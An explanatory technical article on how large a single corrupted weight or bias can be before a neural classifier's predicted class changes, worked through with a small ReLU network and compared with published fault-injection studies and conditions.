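# Logit Margins and Fault Tolerance in Neural Classifiers: How Large a Single Parameter Fault Can Be Before the Predicted Class Changes

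## Classifiers, stored parameters and what counts as a tolerated fault

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs of clothing into shirts, coats and sneakers. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The scores depend on parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training that the program reads from memory whenever it runs. Even simple classifiers have thousands of them. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a classifier with no hidden layer that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten kinds of clothing and has 7,840 weights and 10 biases.

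An error in one stored parameter shifts the classifier's scores. The predicted class often stays the same because the highest score was well above the others. The size of the error needed to change the class depends on that gap and on the parameter's position in the network.

Hardware faults and deliberate attacks can both corrupt a classifier's stored parameters. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) names radiation and electrical noise as causes, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds latent defects in the silicon and ageing circuits. *MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026) describes memories that run at a reduced supply voltage to save power, which steeply increases errors. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (Alam, Bag and colleagues, 2019) addresses attackers who corrupt a parameter with a laser or a disturbed clock signal. After any of these faults,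 the program may return an answer as usual instead of crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption.

### From input to predicted class

Alam and colleagues worked with feedforward networks that have a single hidden layer, the simplest type that shows every effect of interest. In these networks, values pass from the input through the hidden layer to the output, without loops.

Each hidden neuron multiplies every input value by a weight, sums the products and adds another number, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. A fixed function then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output, or activation. The function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* describes ReLU as the most popular choice because of its simplicity and good performance.

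The output layer computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class, with no ReLU afterwards. These sums are the logits. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, a rule called argmax.

Many classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Because the exponential function always increases, the largest logit gets the largest probability. Dive into Deep Learning therefore advises that users who need only the top class can skip the exponentials, and Alam and colleagues did so in their hardware version to save computation. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect them. If a decision depends on the probability itself, such as sending every case below 90% to a human, a fault much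 too small to change the class could still change the outcome.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network, the running example from here on, has two inputs, three hidden neurons and three classes, A, B and C. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The input is (1, 2).

| Hidden neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
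| 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

In the row for neuron 3, for example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.5, the bias raises it to −1, and ReLU turns −1 into 0. The neuron therefore adds nothing to any class score for this input, but its parameters are still stored in memory and can still develop faults.

| Class | Weights from neurons 1, 2, 3 | Bias | Logit | Gap to A |
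|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, −1 | 0 | 5 | – |
| B | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The logit of A, for example, is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 + 0 = 5. A has the largest logit, so it is the predicted class. Softmax would give probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, in the same order. The network stores 21 parameters: six weights and three biases in the hidden layer, and nine weights and three biases in the output layer.

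### Logit gaps, the margin and ties

For a given input, the logit gap to a rival class is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of that rival. With p for the predicted class, r for the rival and y for a logit:

gap(r) = y(p) − y(r)

The margin is the smallest of these gaps, which is the gap to the runner-up. In the example, the gaps are 2 (to B) and 4 (to C), so the margin is 2.

The separate gaps are useful alongside the margin. A fault that affects only the logit of C must close a gap of 4 to change the predicted class, so the margin of 2 would understate the fault the network can tolerate. Yayla and Kumar also define a gap for every rival class, because a network with a large gap between the winner and the runner-up may still have other classes close behind the runner-up.

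Sources differ on which class the margin is measured from. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) and *Dive into Deep Learning* measure it from the true class, which is the one given by the data's label. This margin is negative whenever the classifier is wrong. For example, if the true class for the input (1, 2) were B, the margin would be 3 − 5 = −2. Yayla and Kumar measure from the predicted class, as in the definition above, so their margin cannot be negative in a fault-free network. The two margins are equal whenever the classifier is right. Measuring from the predicted class suits the study of faults better, because the aim is to find out whether a fault changes the prediction. It also needs no label, so an engineer can compute the margin for a live input whose true class is unknown.

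When two classes tie for the highest logit, software needs a rule for choosing between them. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, *torch.argmax* returns whichever tied class the program lists first. If a fault raised B's logit in the example from 3 to 5, matching A's, the output would still be A because A is listed before B. If the programmer had listed B first, the same fault would have changed the output to B.

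A definition of tolerance should not depend on how ties between classes are broken. Yayla and Kumar allow an arbitrary choice among tied classes and count a margin of zero after a fault as a misclassification. Alam and colleagues call a fault tolerated when the rival's logit stays below the winner's and harmful when it rises above, but they do not classify exact ties. It is safer to count a fault as tolerated only while the predicted class's logit is higher than every other, so that a tie is not tolerated. For parameters that can take any real value, this choice affects only the single value at the boundary. Where weights are integers, as in the hardware of Alam and colleagues, exact ties can occur in practice.

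### The fault model

A fault model specifies which faults can occur. The one used here assumes that no fault occurred during training and that exactly one stored weight or bias is wrong when the network is used. If the correct value is w, the network computes with w + δ, where δ can be positive or negative. The input, the other parameters and the arithmetic are correct. Alam and colleagues make the same assumptions and allow the wrong value to be anything, including zero, a random number or the result of one or more flipped bits.

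For a given input, parameter and direction of change, the tolerance threshold is the smallest size of δ at which the predicted class no longer has the single highest logit. The tolerant set contains all values of δ, in both directions, for which the predicted class stays the same. The size of δ produced by an actual bit flip depends on the format in which the computer stores the number.

These definitions depend little on how long a fault lasts. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, repeat a standard division into permanent, transient and intermittent faults. For a single input, the three types are equivalent, provided that the parameter is wrong while the network processes that input. Duration matters over many inputs, because a weight that stays corrupted has the same δ for all of them while the logit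 gaps differ, so one fault can change the predicted class for some inputs and not others.

Bires and colleagues describe single-bit faults, one at a time, as the common model in statistical fault injection, which corrupts a sample of bits to estimate how often answers change. They grant that real hardware may produce errors of several bits, or errors that cluster in time and place. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) supports this caveat. It reports a simulation, run for more than three million simulator hours, of faults in the logic gates of a production-class graphics processor. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns, and other results had turned into zero, infinity or "not a number", the code that a computer stores for an undefined result.

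This finding is a more serious problem for a single-bit fault model than for a single-parameter model, because five flipped bits in one stored weight still amount to one δ. A weight that drops to zero also fits the single-parameter model, with δ = −w. The model does not cover faults in the arithmetic circuits, events that corrupt several parameters together, or undefined values, which have no size. The crash of a whole neuron corrupts several parameters, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues represent it as the loss of all the neuron's incoming weights at once. The graphics-processor study concerns errors that arise in the chip's logic, so its proportions may not carry over to weights corrupted in memory.

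### Same prediction, right prediction, same accuracy

A fault can be called tolerated if the predicted class for an input stays the same, if a correct prediction stays correct, or if accuracy over a data set does not change. These criteria are easy to confuse, but a network can meet one and fail another.

A classifier tolerates a fault on a given input if its predicted class stays the same, whether or not that class is correct. For example, a classifier that labels a coat as a shirt, and still does so after a weight is corrupted, has tolerated the fault. The thresholds and the tolerant set describe tolerance in this sense.

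A fault can make a correct answer wrong only on inputs that the fault-free network classifies correctly. On those inputs, the answer stays correct exactly when the predicted class stays the same. On other inputs, a fault may change a wrong answer into the right one or into a different wrong one, which changes the prediction without losing a correct answer. Suppose again that the true class of (1, 2) is B. A fault that raises B's logit above those of A and C corrects the prediction, but it still counts as a fault that the network did not tolerate.

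Accuracy is the share of inputs in a data set for which the predicted class equals the label, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* sets out. A fault that changes no predictions leaves accuracy unchanged, but accuracy can also stay the same when predictions change, because newly correct predictions can offset newly wrong ones. For example, if a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and a fault makes 12 correct predictions wrong and 12 wrong predictions correct, accuracy stays at 90% even though at least 24 predictions have changed.

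The choice among these measures affects published figures. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), a study of anomaly detection on satellites, reports both an absolute and a relative rate of silent data corruption. The absolute rate is measured on one fixed set of correctly classified samples for all models, while the relative rate uses a separate subset for each model, according to that model's accuracy. Yayla and Kumar define a misclassification as a departure from the error-free prediction, but give their main results as accuracy. Alam and colleagues, whose networks imitate a component of a cipher, avoid the problem by using only networks with 100% accuracy on the training data, which in their case leaves no wrong answers for a fault to correct.

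### Complete and partial fault tolerance

The definition of tolerance so far covers one fault and one input. A claim that a whole network is fault-tolerant must specify how many faults and inputs it covers. The usual distinction goes back to Phatak and Koren's *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets* (1995). A network has complete fault tolerance if it withstands every possible single fault in the model, and partial fault tolerance if it withstands some of them.

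Phatak and Koren studied permanent "stuck-at" faults, in which a component holds one fixed value regardless of what it should compute. They built more tolerant networks by replicating the hidden neurons, and derived a lower bound on the redundancy needed to tolerate all single faults. They found that complete tolerance requires at least triple modular redundancy, the standard scheme of three copies and a majority vote. Few designers will want that much redundancy, and Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, consider even traditional duplication too expensive for neural networks.

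Alam and colleagues cite Phatak and Koren for the claim that networks built from ordinary weighted sums reach only partial tolerance. When δ has no upper limit, this is because a large enough increase in a rival class's output bias will raise that class's logit above the predicted class's, whatever the finite gap between them. No unprotected classifier of this kind can therefore withstand every single-parameter fault. Complete tolerance becomes a sensible aim once something limits δ, such as the range of the number format, or once a mechanism outside the network catches the error.

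Alam and colleagues measure partial tolerance as the percentage of all combinations of parameter, wrong value and input that produce a faulty output. A completely tolerant network scores zero. The measure works because their parameters are integers with a limited number of digits, so each parameter has a finite number of possible wrong values. It gives every wrong value the same weight, however likely the hardware is to produce it.

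El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a network fault tolerant if random failures have only a small probability of raising its loss (the penalty score that training tries to reduce) by more than a set amount. This guarantee covers many simultaneous failures, which the single-fault model cannot do. But loss can rise without changing the predicted class, and because the probability is taken over inputs as well as failures, an individual input may have hardly any protection.

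Tolerance thresholds give more detail than either summary because they show which parameter is fragile, in which direction and by how much. The example network has 21 parameters, each of which can change in two directions, so there are 42 thresholds to find for the input (1, 2).

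## Faults in the output layer: thresholds read directly from the logit gaps

The output layer holds 12 of the example network's 21 parameters, and therefore 24 of the 42 thresholds. These thresholds are the easiest to find, because only argmax comes after this layer. A fault in one output parameter changes the logit of only one class. Alam and colleagues give the conditions for output biases and output weights in their equations 4 and 5.

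### A corrupted output bias

If the stored bias of class k is wrong by δ, the network computes y(k) + δ instead of y(k). The activations do not depend on the output biases, so no other logit changes.

Suppose that the bias belongs to a rival class r. Lowering it pushes down a logit that had already lost, which cannot change the prediction. Raising it brings r closer to the predicted class p, and the prediction survives exactly when

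δ < gap(r)

The condition is sufficient because any such δ leaves y(r) + δ below y(p), while the other rivals stay below y(p). It is also necessary because the two classes tie at δ = gap(r), and r has the higher logit for any larger δ. The gaps to the other rivals do not affect this threshold.

If the bias belongs to p itself, raising it only lengthens the lead. Lowering it shortens the lead over every rival by the same amount. The prediction therefore survives exactly when y(p) + δ > y(r) for every rival r, which means that δ must be greater than −gap(r) for every r. The runner-up has the smallest gap and sets the limit:

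δ > −margin

While this holds, p is ahead of the runner-up and so of everyone else. Once it fails, the runner-up has at least drawn level.

Which class replaces the original one depends on which bias is faulty. Raising another class's bias far enough makes the network predict that class. Lowering the predicted class's bias can only change the prediction to the runner-up, however large the error, because the other logits keep their order. In the example network, no error in A's bias can change the prediction to C.

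Alam and colleagues reach the same result, but they write the faulty bias as the correct one "± δ", so their δ is a size without a sign, and only the surrounding text explains which direction does harm. A reader who takes δ as a signed number will go wrong for the predicted class, because an error of −100 in A's bias is less than 2 yet changes the prediction. Applying the limit to the size of the error in both directions is safe but too strict, since lowering B's bias by 100 does no harm. Their condition for the predicted class must also hold "for all r", which amounts to using the margin. They start from the correct class, so for an input that the network misclassifies, the predicted class has to take its place.

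The threshold for a rival's bias is the logit gap itself, so anyone who can adjust the bias and watch the answer can measure the gap without seeing the logits. Some language-model services allow this by letting users add a bias to the logit of a token (a word or part of a word). Chen and Gong (2026) explain in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that earlier researchers used such biases to recover the differences between hidden logits. In exact arithmetic, the token choice changes where the added bias equals the difference. Computers round each sum to a nearby number they can store, and this rounding, together with the rule for ties, can shift the switching point slightly. Just below 32, neighbouring numbers in the common 32-bit format are about two millionths apart, which is negligible compared with a gap of 2.

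### Attacks on a single bias

An attacker can use the same condition to choose a fault that changes the prediction. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) proposed the single bias attack in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*. According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), this attack raises the output bias of the class the attacker wants. The increase has to exceed the gap between the predicted class's logit and the logit of the class the attacker wants.

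According to *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019), the attack cannot be extended to several images with several target classes. This follows from the bias condition, because a corrupted bias adds the same δ for every input. Raising B's bias can therefore change predictions to B but not to any other class. It also changes the prediction for every input whose gap to B is smaller than δ, including inputs the attacker did not mean to affect.

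Alam and colleagues nevertheless found that the output biases in their standard networks were completely fault-tolerant. The two results are compatible, because a fault in a bias cannot close a logit gap wider than the largest error the bias's number format allows. Presumably, every gap in their networks was wider than that.

### A corrupted output weight

An output weight connects one hidden neuron to one class, and the network multiplies it by the neuron's activation. With h for that activation, an error of δ in the weight shifts the logit by δ × h. The decision depends only on how far the logit moves, so the bias conditions carry over, proofs included, with δ × h in place of δ:

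δ × h < gap(r), for a weight into a rival class r

δ × h > −margin, for a weight into the predicted class

To get a limit on δ itself, divide by the activation. The direction of the harmful change then depends on the activation's sign.

| Activation h | Weight into rival r | Weight into the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | An increase must stay below gap(r) ÷ h | A decrease must stay below margin ÷ h |
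| Zero | Any change is harmless | Any change is harmless |
| Negative | A decrease must stay below gap(r) ÷ the size of h | An increase must stay below margin ÷ the size of h |

The top row is equation 5 of Alam and colleagues, with the directions added. Their formula divides by the activation but doesn't address the case where it is zero. ReLU rules out negative activations but not zero, where the fraction is undefined. A neuron with zero activation contributes nothing to any logit, so its outgoing weights can take any finite value without affecting the result. An infinite weight can still affect it, because computers evaluate infinity times zero as "not a number". A different input may activate the neuron, and the same corrupted weight would then affect the logits.

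Other activation functions can produce negative activations. Leaky ReLU, which Evans and Tanner used in one of their test networks, multiplies negative pre-activations by a small positive slope instead of replacing them with zero. If the example network used leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1, neuron 3's pre-activation of −1 would give an activation of −0.1 rather than 0. The logits of A and B would become 5.1 and 2.9, a gap of 2.2. Increasing B's weight from neuron 3 by any amount would then leave the predicted class unchanged, because a larger weight on a negative activation lowers B's logit. Decreasing the weight by 22 would raise B's logit by 2.2 and produce a tie.

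*Fault Sneaking Attack* claims that biases relate more directly to the output than weights do. As evidence, it reports that an attack on the last layer usually has to change fewer biases than weights to reach the same goal. This count does not measure how large each change must be. A bias behaves like a weight from a neuron whose activation is always 1, so whether a weight change moves the logit further than an equal bias change depends on the activation of the weight's input neuron. The weight change moves the logit twice as far if that activation is 2, and half as far if it is 0.5.

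### Thresholds in the example network

For the input (1, 2), A's logit exceeds B's by 2 and C's by 4. The table shows how far each parameter can change in the direction that reduces A's lead before the predicted class changes. Changes in the opposite direction never alter the prediction here.

| Parameter | Class A (predicted) | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Decrease below 2 | Increase below 2 | Increase below 4 |
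| Weight from neuron 1 (activation 2) | Decrease below 1 | Increase below 1 | Increase below 2 |
| Weight from neuron 2 (activation 1) | Decrease below 2 | Increase below 2 | Increase below 4 |
| Weight from neuron 3 (activation 0) | Any change | Any change | Any change |

Recomputing a logit confirms any of these entries. B's weight from neuron 1 is 0.5. If a fault raises it by 1, to 1.5, B's logit becomes 1.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0.5 = 5, equal to A's. If the fault raises it by only 0.9, B's logit is 4.8 and the predicted class is still A.

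The table also shows whether the prediction changes when a stored weight drops to zero. A's weight from neuron 1 is 2, so losing it is a decrease of 2, twice the limit. A's logit falls to 1 and the network predicts B. A's weight from neuron 2 is 1, so losing it is a decrease of 1, which is within the limit of 2. A's logit falls to 4 and the network still predicts A.

Of the 24 combinations of output parameter and direction, nine have a finite threshold. For the other 15, an error of any size leaves the predicted class unchanged, six because neuron 3 is silent and nine because the change favours A.

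### Why the margin alone does not fix the threshold

Yayla and Kumar write that the difference between the two largest logits "governs" a network's ability to tolerate errors in its parameters. This is nearly right for the output biases, whose smallest threshold equals the margin, but a weight's threshold also depends on the activation it multiplies. In the example, the margin is always 2, but the finite thresholds range from 1 to 4.

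A larger margin can come with more fragile weights. If the example network's input changes from (1, 2) to (1, 4), neurons 1 and 2 both have an activation of 3, neuron 3 stays silent, and the logits of A, B and C are 9, 6.5 and 0. The margin grows from 2 to 2.5, and the biases of A and B tolerate correspondingly larger errors. But the limit on increases in B's weight from neuron 1 falls from 1 to 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83, and the limit for its weight from neuron 2 falls from 2 to the same value. The limits on decreases in A's two weights fall by the same amounts. The limit for C's weight from neuron 2 also falls, from 4 to 9 ÷ 3 = 3. Ranking the two inputs by margin therefore gives the wrong order of fault tolerance for five of the six output weights from the active neurons.

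Strongly active neurons therefore make their outgoing weights fragile. With ReLU, the most fragile output weight for an input is the one that connects the most active neuron to the predicted class or the runner-up. Its threshold is the margin divided by that neuron's activation. When many output weights change at once, their fragility depends instead on the combined size of all the activations, as Evans and Tanner show. Rescaling a network's layers can change the activations, and therefore the thresholds, without changing any logit.

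The fault counts of Alam and colleagues are weak evidence of this fragility. In their standard network with 128 hidden neurons, output weights accounted for 6,810 of the 6,978 faulty outputs, or nearly 98%. But output weights also make up about 96% of that network's parameters (32,768 of 34,176), so their number alone would produce almost the same share. The count is also hard to reconcile with their observation that almost all of the output weights can cause faulty outputs. If each faulty output comes from one corrupted weight, 6,810 faulty outputs can involve at most about a fifth of the output weights.

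Liu and Chen (2026) provide better evidence in *Rotated Robustness*. They flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, using 500 random seeds. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Most runs stayed close to normal, but 26 exceeded a perplexity of 100, and the worst reached 6,442. When they replayed the faults from representative failures one at a time, they found single bit flips that could reproduce a collapse. All the faults they traced affected weights that multiply input channel 706. Its activation reached about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same weight error therefore does at least 30 times as much immediate damage on channel 706 as on a typical neighbour.

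These weights sit in layers inside the model, so the effect of an error on the final answer also depends on later layers, and perplexity does not measure how many predictions change. As in the output layer, though, a weight error changes the layer's output by the error times the activation. Liu and Chen based a defence on this. They rotate the activations, which mixes the channels, and apply a matching rotation to the weights so that the layer's output stays the same in exact arithmetic. Spreading one strong activation evenly over d channels divides its size by the square root of d. With 100 channels, an activation of 6 becomes 0.6 in each, so an error in any one weight has a tenth of the effect it would have had on the original channel.

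## Faults in the hidden layer: shared shifts, switched-off neurons and one-sided limits

The example network's other nine parameters, three biases and six weights, are in the hidden layer and account for the remaining 18 thresholds. An error in any of them changes one neuron's activation, which can shift all three logits at once. Whether the predicted class changes depends on how much the neuron's weights to that class and to its rivals differ, and on how far the activation can move under ReLU.

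### A corrupted hidden bias

Suppose the bias of one hidden neuron is wrong by δ. Let h be the neuron's correct activation and v(k) its outgoing weight to class k. If the pre-activation is positive both before and after the fault, ReLU passes it on unchanged, so the activation becomes h + δ and the logit of each class k shifts by δ × v(k).

The predicted class p shifts by δ × v(p) and a rival r shifts by δ × v(r). Only the difference between these shifts affects the gap:

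new gap(r) = gap(r) + δ × (v(p) − v(r))

The prediction survives exactly when the new gap is positive for every rival.

Neuron 2 in the example has outgoing weights of 1 to A, 1.5 to B and −1 to C. If a fault raises its bias by 3, A's logit goes from 5 to 8, B's from 3 to 7.5 and C's from 1 to −2. B has gained 4.5, more than twice the original margin of 2, but A has gained 3 and still leads by 0.5. Raising the bias by 4 would tie A and B at 9.

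A rise in a hidden neuron's activation shrinks p's lead over every rival whose outgoing weight from that neuron is larger than p's, and widens its lead over every rival whose weight is smaller. A fall does the reverse. A's weight from neuron 1 is 2, larger than B's 0.5 and C's 1, so no rise in neuron 1's bias can change the prediction. A's weight from neuron 3 is −1, the smallest of the three, so any rise in neuron 3's activation shrinks A's lead over both rivals.

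ReLU's output has no upper limit, so an attacker can target hidden biases. According to *SNIFF* (2020), a study of fault attacks that reverse-engineer networks, the single bias attack can change a hidden bias instead of an output bias when the network uses ReLU or a similar function. A bounded function such as the sigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1, would limit the shift no matter how large the error in the bias.

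The attacker has less choice here than in the output layer. A large enough rise always makes the network predict the class with the largest outgoing weight from the neuron, which is A for neuron 1 and B for neurons 2 and 3. Lowering neuron 1's bias can change the prediction only to B. No single fault in the hidden layer makes the example network predict C for the input (1, 2), but raising C's output bias by more than 4 does.

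### Shared shifts cancel

If a neuron has equal outgoing weights to classes p and r, the factor v(p) − v(r) is zero, so no error in the neuron's bias can change the gap between their logits. If its outgoing weights to all classes are equal, the bias can take any value without affecting the prediction, because the fault adds the same amount to every logit.

Evans and Tanner prove a similar result for compressing the output layer. The compression splits the layer's weight matrix into simple components and discards the weakest. If a discarded component contributes equally to the scores of the true class and its strongest rival, the gap between those scores does not change. A third class may still gain from the removal, so the hidden-bias condition must hold for every rival, not just the runner-up.

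Cancellation is exact for real numbers, but rounding on a computer can spoil it. Suppose a neuron has an outgoing weight of 1 to every class and a fault raises its activation to a billion. Near a billion, neighbouring numbers in the common 32-bit floating-point format are 64 apart. If a billion were added to each of the example's logits of 5, 3 and 1, they would all round to the same number and tie.

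### Putting ReLU back

The derivation so far assumed that the pre-activation stays positive. Evans and Tanner state the same restriction for their exact formula, in which ReLU can be ignored only if its inputs are strictly positive both before and after the change. A fault in one neuron changes only that neuron's pre-activation, so it is the only one to check.

To drop the assumption, write z for the correct pre-activation and s for the actual change in activation:

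s = ReLU(z + δ) − ReLU(z)

The predicted class stays the same exactly when gap(r) + s × (v(p) − v(r)) is positive for every rival r. For an active neuron with a rising bias, s equals δ, as it would without ReLU. ReLU makes a difference when the fault pushes the neuron down to zero or when the neuron's input to ReLU was already negative.

When a neuron's bias falls, its activation can drop by at most h, its whole value. At zero the neuron is off, and lowering the bias further has no effect. The lead over r can therefore shrink by at most h × (v(p) − v(r)), which is the neuron's original contribution to that lead. The fall can change the prediction only if, for some r, this contribution is at least as large as the lead itself.

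An engineer can test whether lowering a hidden neuron's bias could change the predicted class by setting the neuron's activation to zero and recomputing the logits. If the predicted class still leads, no decrease in that bias can change it, because reducing the activation only partway leaves each logit gap between its original value and its value with the neuron off.

| Neuron set to zero | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Result |
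|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | B replaces A |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | A still leads |
| 3 (already off) | 5 | 3 | 1 | No change |

Neuron 1 fails the test because it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to A's lead over B, which is only 2. The network still predicts A if neuron 1's bias drops by less than 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4/3, but a drop of exactly 4/3 ties A and B at 7/3. Neuron 2 passes, so the network still predicts A however far that neuron's bias drops.

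Attackers can produce this fault directly. *SNIFF* recounts a 2018 experiment in which Breier and colleagues used a laser to disturb the instructions running on a microcontroller. With ReLU, the disturbance always forced the neuron's output to zero. The disturbance affects the computation rather than a stored parameter, but while it lasts it has the same effect as a bias low enough to turn the neuron off. In the example network, it would change the prediction only if it hit neuron 1.

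Engineers who study faults in AI chips call this effect masking. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) notes that the activation function or later rounding may hide the error from a changed weight. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) attributes part of the masking in its simulated chip to ReLU turning negative values into zero. It also found that some registers became more sensitive as the chip's grid of arithmetic units grew, because one fault could then spread to several columns and at least one affected value was more likely to be positive and pass through ReLU.

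Masking is complete only if the neuron was off before the fault and stays off. If the fault turns off an active neuron, ReLU limits the damage, but the neuron's contribution is still lost. For neuron 1, that loss is enough to change the prediction.

**A rising bias in a neuron that is off.** The first part of the rise only brings the pre-activation up to zero, and during that part no logit moves. Neuron 3 has a pre-activation of −1, so the first unit of increase merely wakes it. Each further unit takes 1 from A's logit and adds 1 to B's, closing their gap of 2 after one more unit. The threshold is therefore 1 + 1 = 2. In general, for every rival whose outgoing weight is larger than the predicted class's, the limit on a rise is

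δ < wake-up distance + gap(r) ÷ (v(r) − v(p))

where the wake-up distance is how far the pre-activation lies below zero, or zero for an active neuron. The smallest of these limits is the threshold.

Tolerance for a falling bias is unlimited with ReLU because the function is flat below zero, which may not be true of other activation functions. With the leaky ReLU used earlier, which has a slope of 0.1 below zero, the gap between A and C is 4.1. To close it, neuron 2's activation would have to fall by 2.05, from 1 to −1.05. This requires a pre-activation of −10.5, so C would draw level with A if neuron 2's bias dropped by 11.5. The small slope makes this limit large but still finite, so the choice of activation function affects how many parameters are vulnerable at all.

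### Why the tolerant set is a single interval

As δ increases, ReLU(z + δ) rises or stays level. The lead over r equals its original value plus s times a fixed number, v(p) − v(r), so the lead is monotone in δ. As δ increases, the lead never falls if v(p) − v(r) is positive, never rises if it is negative, and stays constant if it is zero.

For each rival, p therefore stays ahead for all values of δ on one side of some limit, or for every value if there is no limit. These values always include δ = 0, since p leads in the fault-free network. The tolerant set is the intersection of these sets across all rivals, so it is a single interval around zero, which may be unbounded on one side or both.

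The three hidden biases in the example all have an interval that ends on one side only:

- neuron 1: δ > −4/3
- neuron 2: δ < 4
- neuron 3: δ < 2

An interval can also have limits on both sides. If neuron 2's activation were 3 instead of 1, with the output biases adjusted to keep the same gaps, a drop of 2 would make C's logit equal to A's before the neuron turned off. The tolerant set would then run from −2 to 4.

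Monotonicity makes thresholds easy to find by trial. If a rise of 4 changes the prediction, every larger rise changes it too, so a tester can halve the search range with each attempt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build *BinFI*, a fault-injection tool that searches upward and downward errors separately for the bit at which faults begin to alter the output. They inject faults into the results of operations inside the network rather than its stored parameters, and they treat monotonicity as an approximation in deep networks. The search still found 99.56% of the critical bits in their tests, with about a fifth of the work of trying every bit.

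The proof needs each parameter to act at a single place. A convolutional layer, common in image classifiers, breaks this condition because it applies the same few weights at many positions in the image. One corrupted weight then changes many neurons, which may switch on at different values of δ. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an error x that reaches a network's output by two routes:

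100 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

This expression falls as x goes from 0 to 1 and then rises steeply. If a gap of 0.5 changed by this amount, with δ in place of x, the predicted class would lose its lead at δ = 0.5 and regain it once δ passed about 1.005. The tolerant set would have two separate pieces, and a tester who tried only δ = 2 would wrongly conclude that every smaller rise was safe. A second hidden layer can have the same effect without reused weights, because one faulty neuron then feeds several others.

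The activation function must also be monotone, and Chen and colleagues name Swish as one that is not. As the pre-activation falls, Swish's output drops below zero and then rises back towards it, so the predicted class could in principle lose its lead as a bias falls and regain it as the bias falls further.

### A corrupted input weight

A hidden neuron multiplies each incoming weight by an input value. If the weight is wrong by δ and the input value is x, the pre-activation shifts by δ × x, which has the same effect as a bias error of that size. The condition for an input weight is therefore the hidden-bias condition with δ × x in place of δ, and dividing the bias thresholds by x gives the weight thresholds. If x is negative, an increase in the weight has the effect of a drop in the bias.

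If x is zero, any finite error in the weight is harmless for that input, because the weight is multiplied by zero. This can protect a large part of a network. For example, if an image's background pixels are zero, no finite error in their weights can affect the prediction. However, many programs shift pixel values before classification so that their average is zero, and a black background is then no longer zero.

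The cipher networks of Alam and colleagues take eight bits as input. Each bit is 0 in exactly half of the 256 possible inputs, so this protection makes any fault in an input weight harmless on at least 128 of them, regardless of the size of the error or the margin.

### The hidden-layer thresholds in the example

For the input (1, 2), a weight from input 1 has the same thresholds as its neuron's bias, and a weight from input 2 has half those thresholds. Changes in the directions not listed never alter the prediction.

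| Hidden neuron | Bias | Weight from input 1 (value 1) | Weight from input 2 (value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (active) | Decrease below 4/3 | Decrease below 4/3 | Decrease below 2/3 |
| 2 (active) | Increase below 4 | Increase below 4 | Increase below 2 |
| 3 (off) | Increase below 2 | Increase below 2 | Increase below 1 |

Nine of these 18 combinations of parameter and direction have a finite threshold, as did nine of the 24 in the output layer, so 24 of the network's 42 thresholds are infinite for this input. The smallest threshold is 2/3, a third of the margin of 2, and belongs to the weight from input 2 to neuron 1. The network therefore tolerates any single-parameter fault smaller than 2/3.

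Neuron 3's outgoing weights can tolerate a fault of any size, but its bias and incoming weights cannot, because they determine whether the neuron stays off. The weight from input 2, which is −1, keeps the neuron's pre-activation below zero. If a fault resets this weight to zero, the pre-activation rises from −1 to 1, the neuron turns on, and A and B tie at 4, which counts as a failure. Resetting any of the other five input weights to zero leaves A in the lead.

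An engineer deciding which parameters to protect could easily miss this weight, because its neuron adds nothing to any logit for this input. Yet losing the weight does more damage than losing either of the weights into neuron 1, the most active neuron in the network.

### Correcting two published conditions

Alam and colleagues give conditions for the hidden layer in their equations 6 and 7. In the notation used here, equation 6, for a hidden bias, reads

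δ < ± gap(r) ÷ (v(r) − v(p))

This matches the first derivation above, which omitted ReLU. The "±" again doesn't specify the direction of the limit, which applies to increases if the denominator is positive and to decreases if it is negative. When the two outgoing weights are equal, the fraction is undefined and no limit applies, because the shifts cancel.

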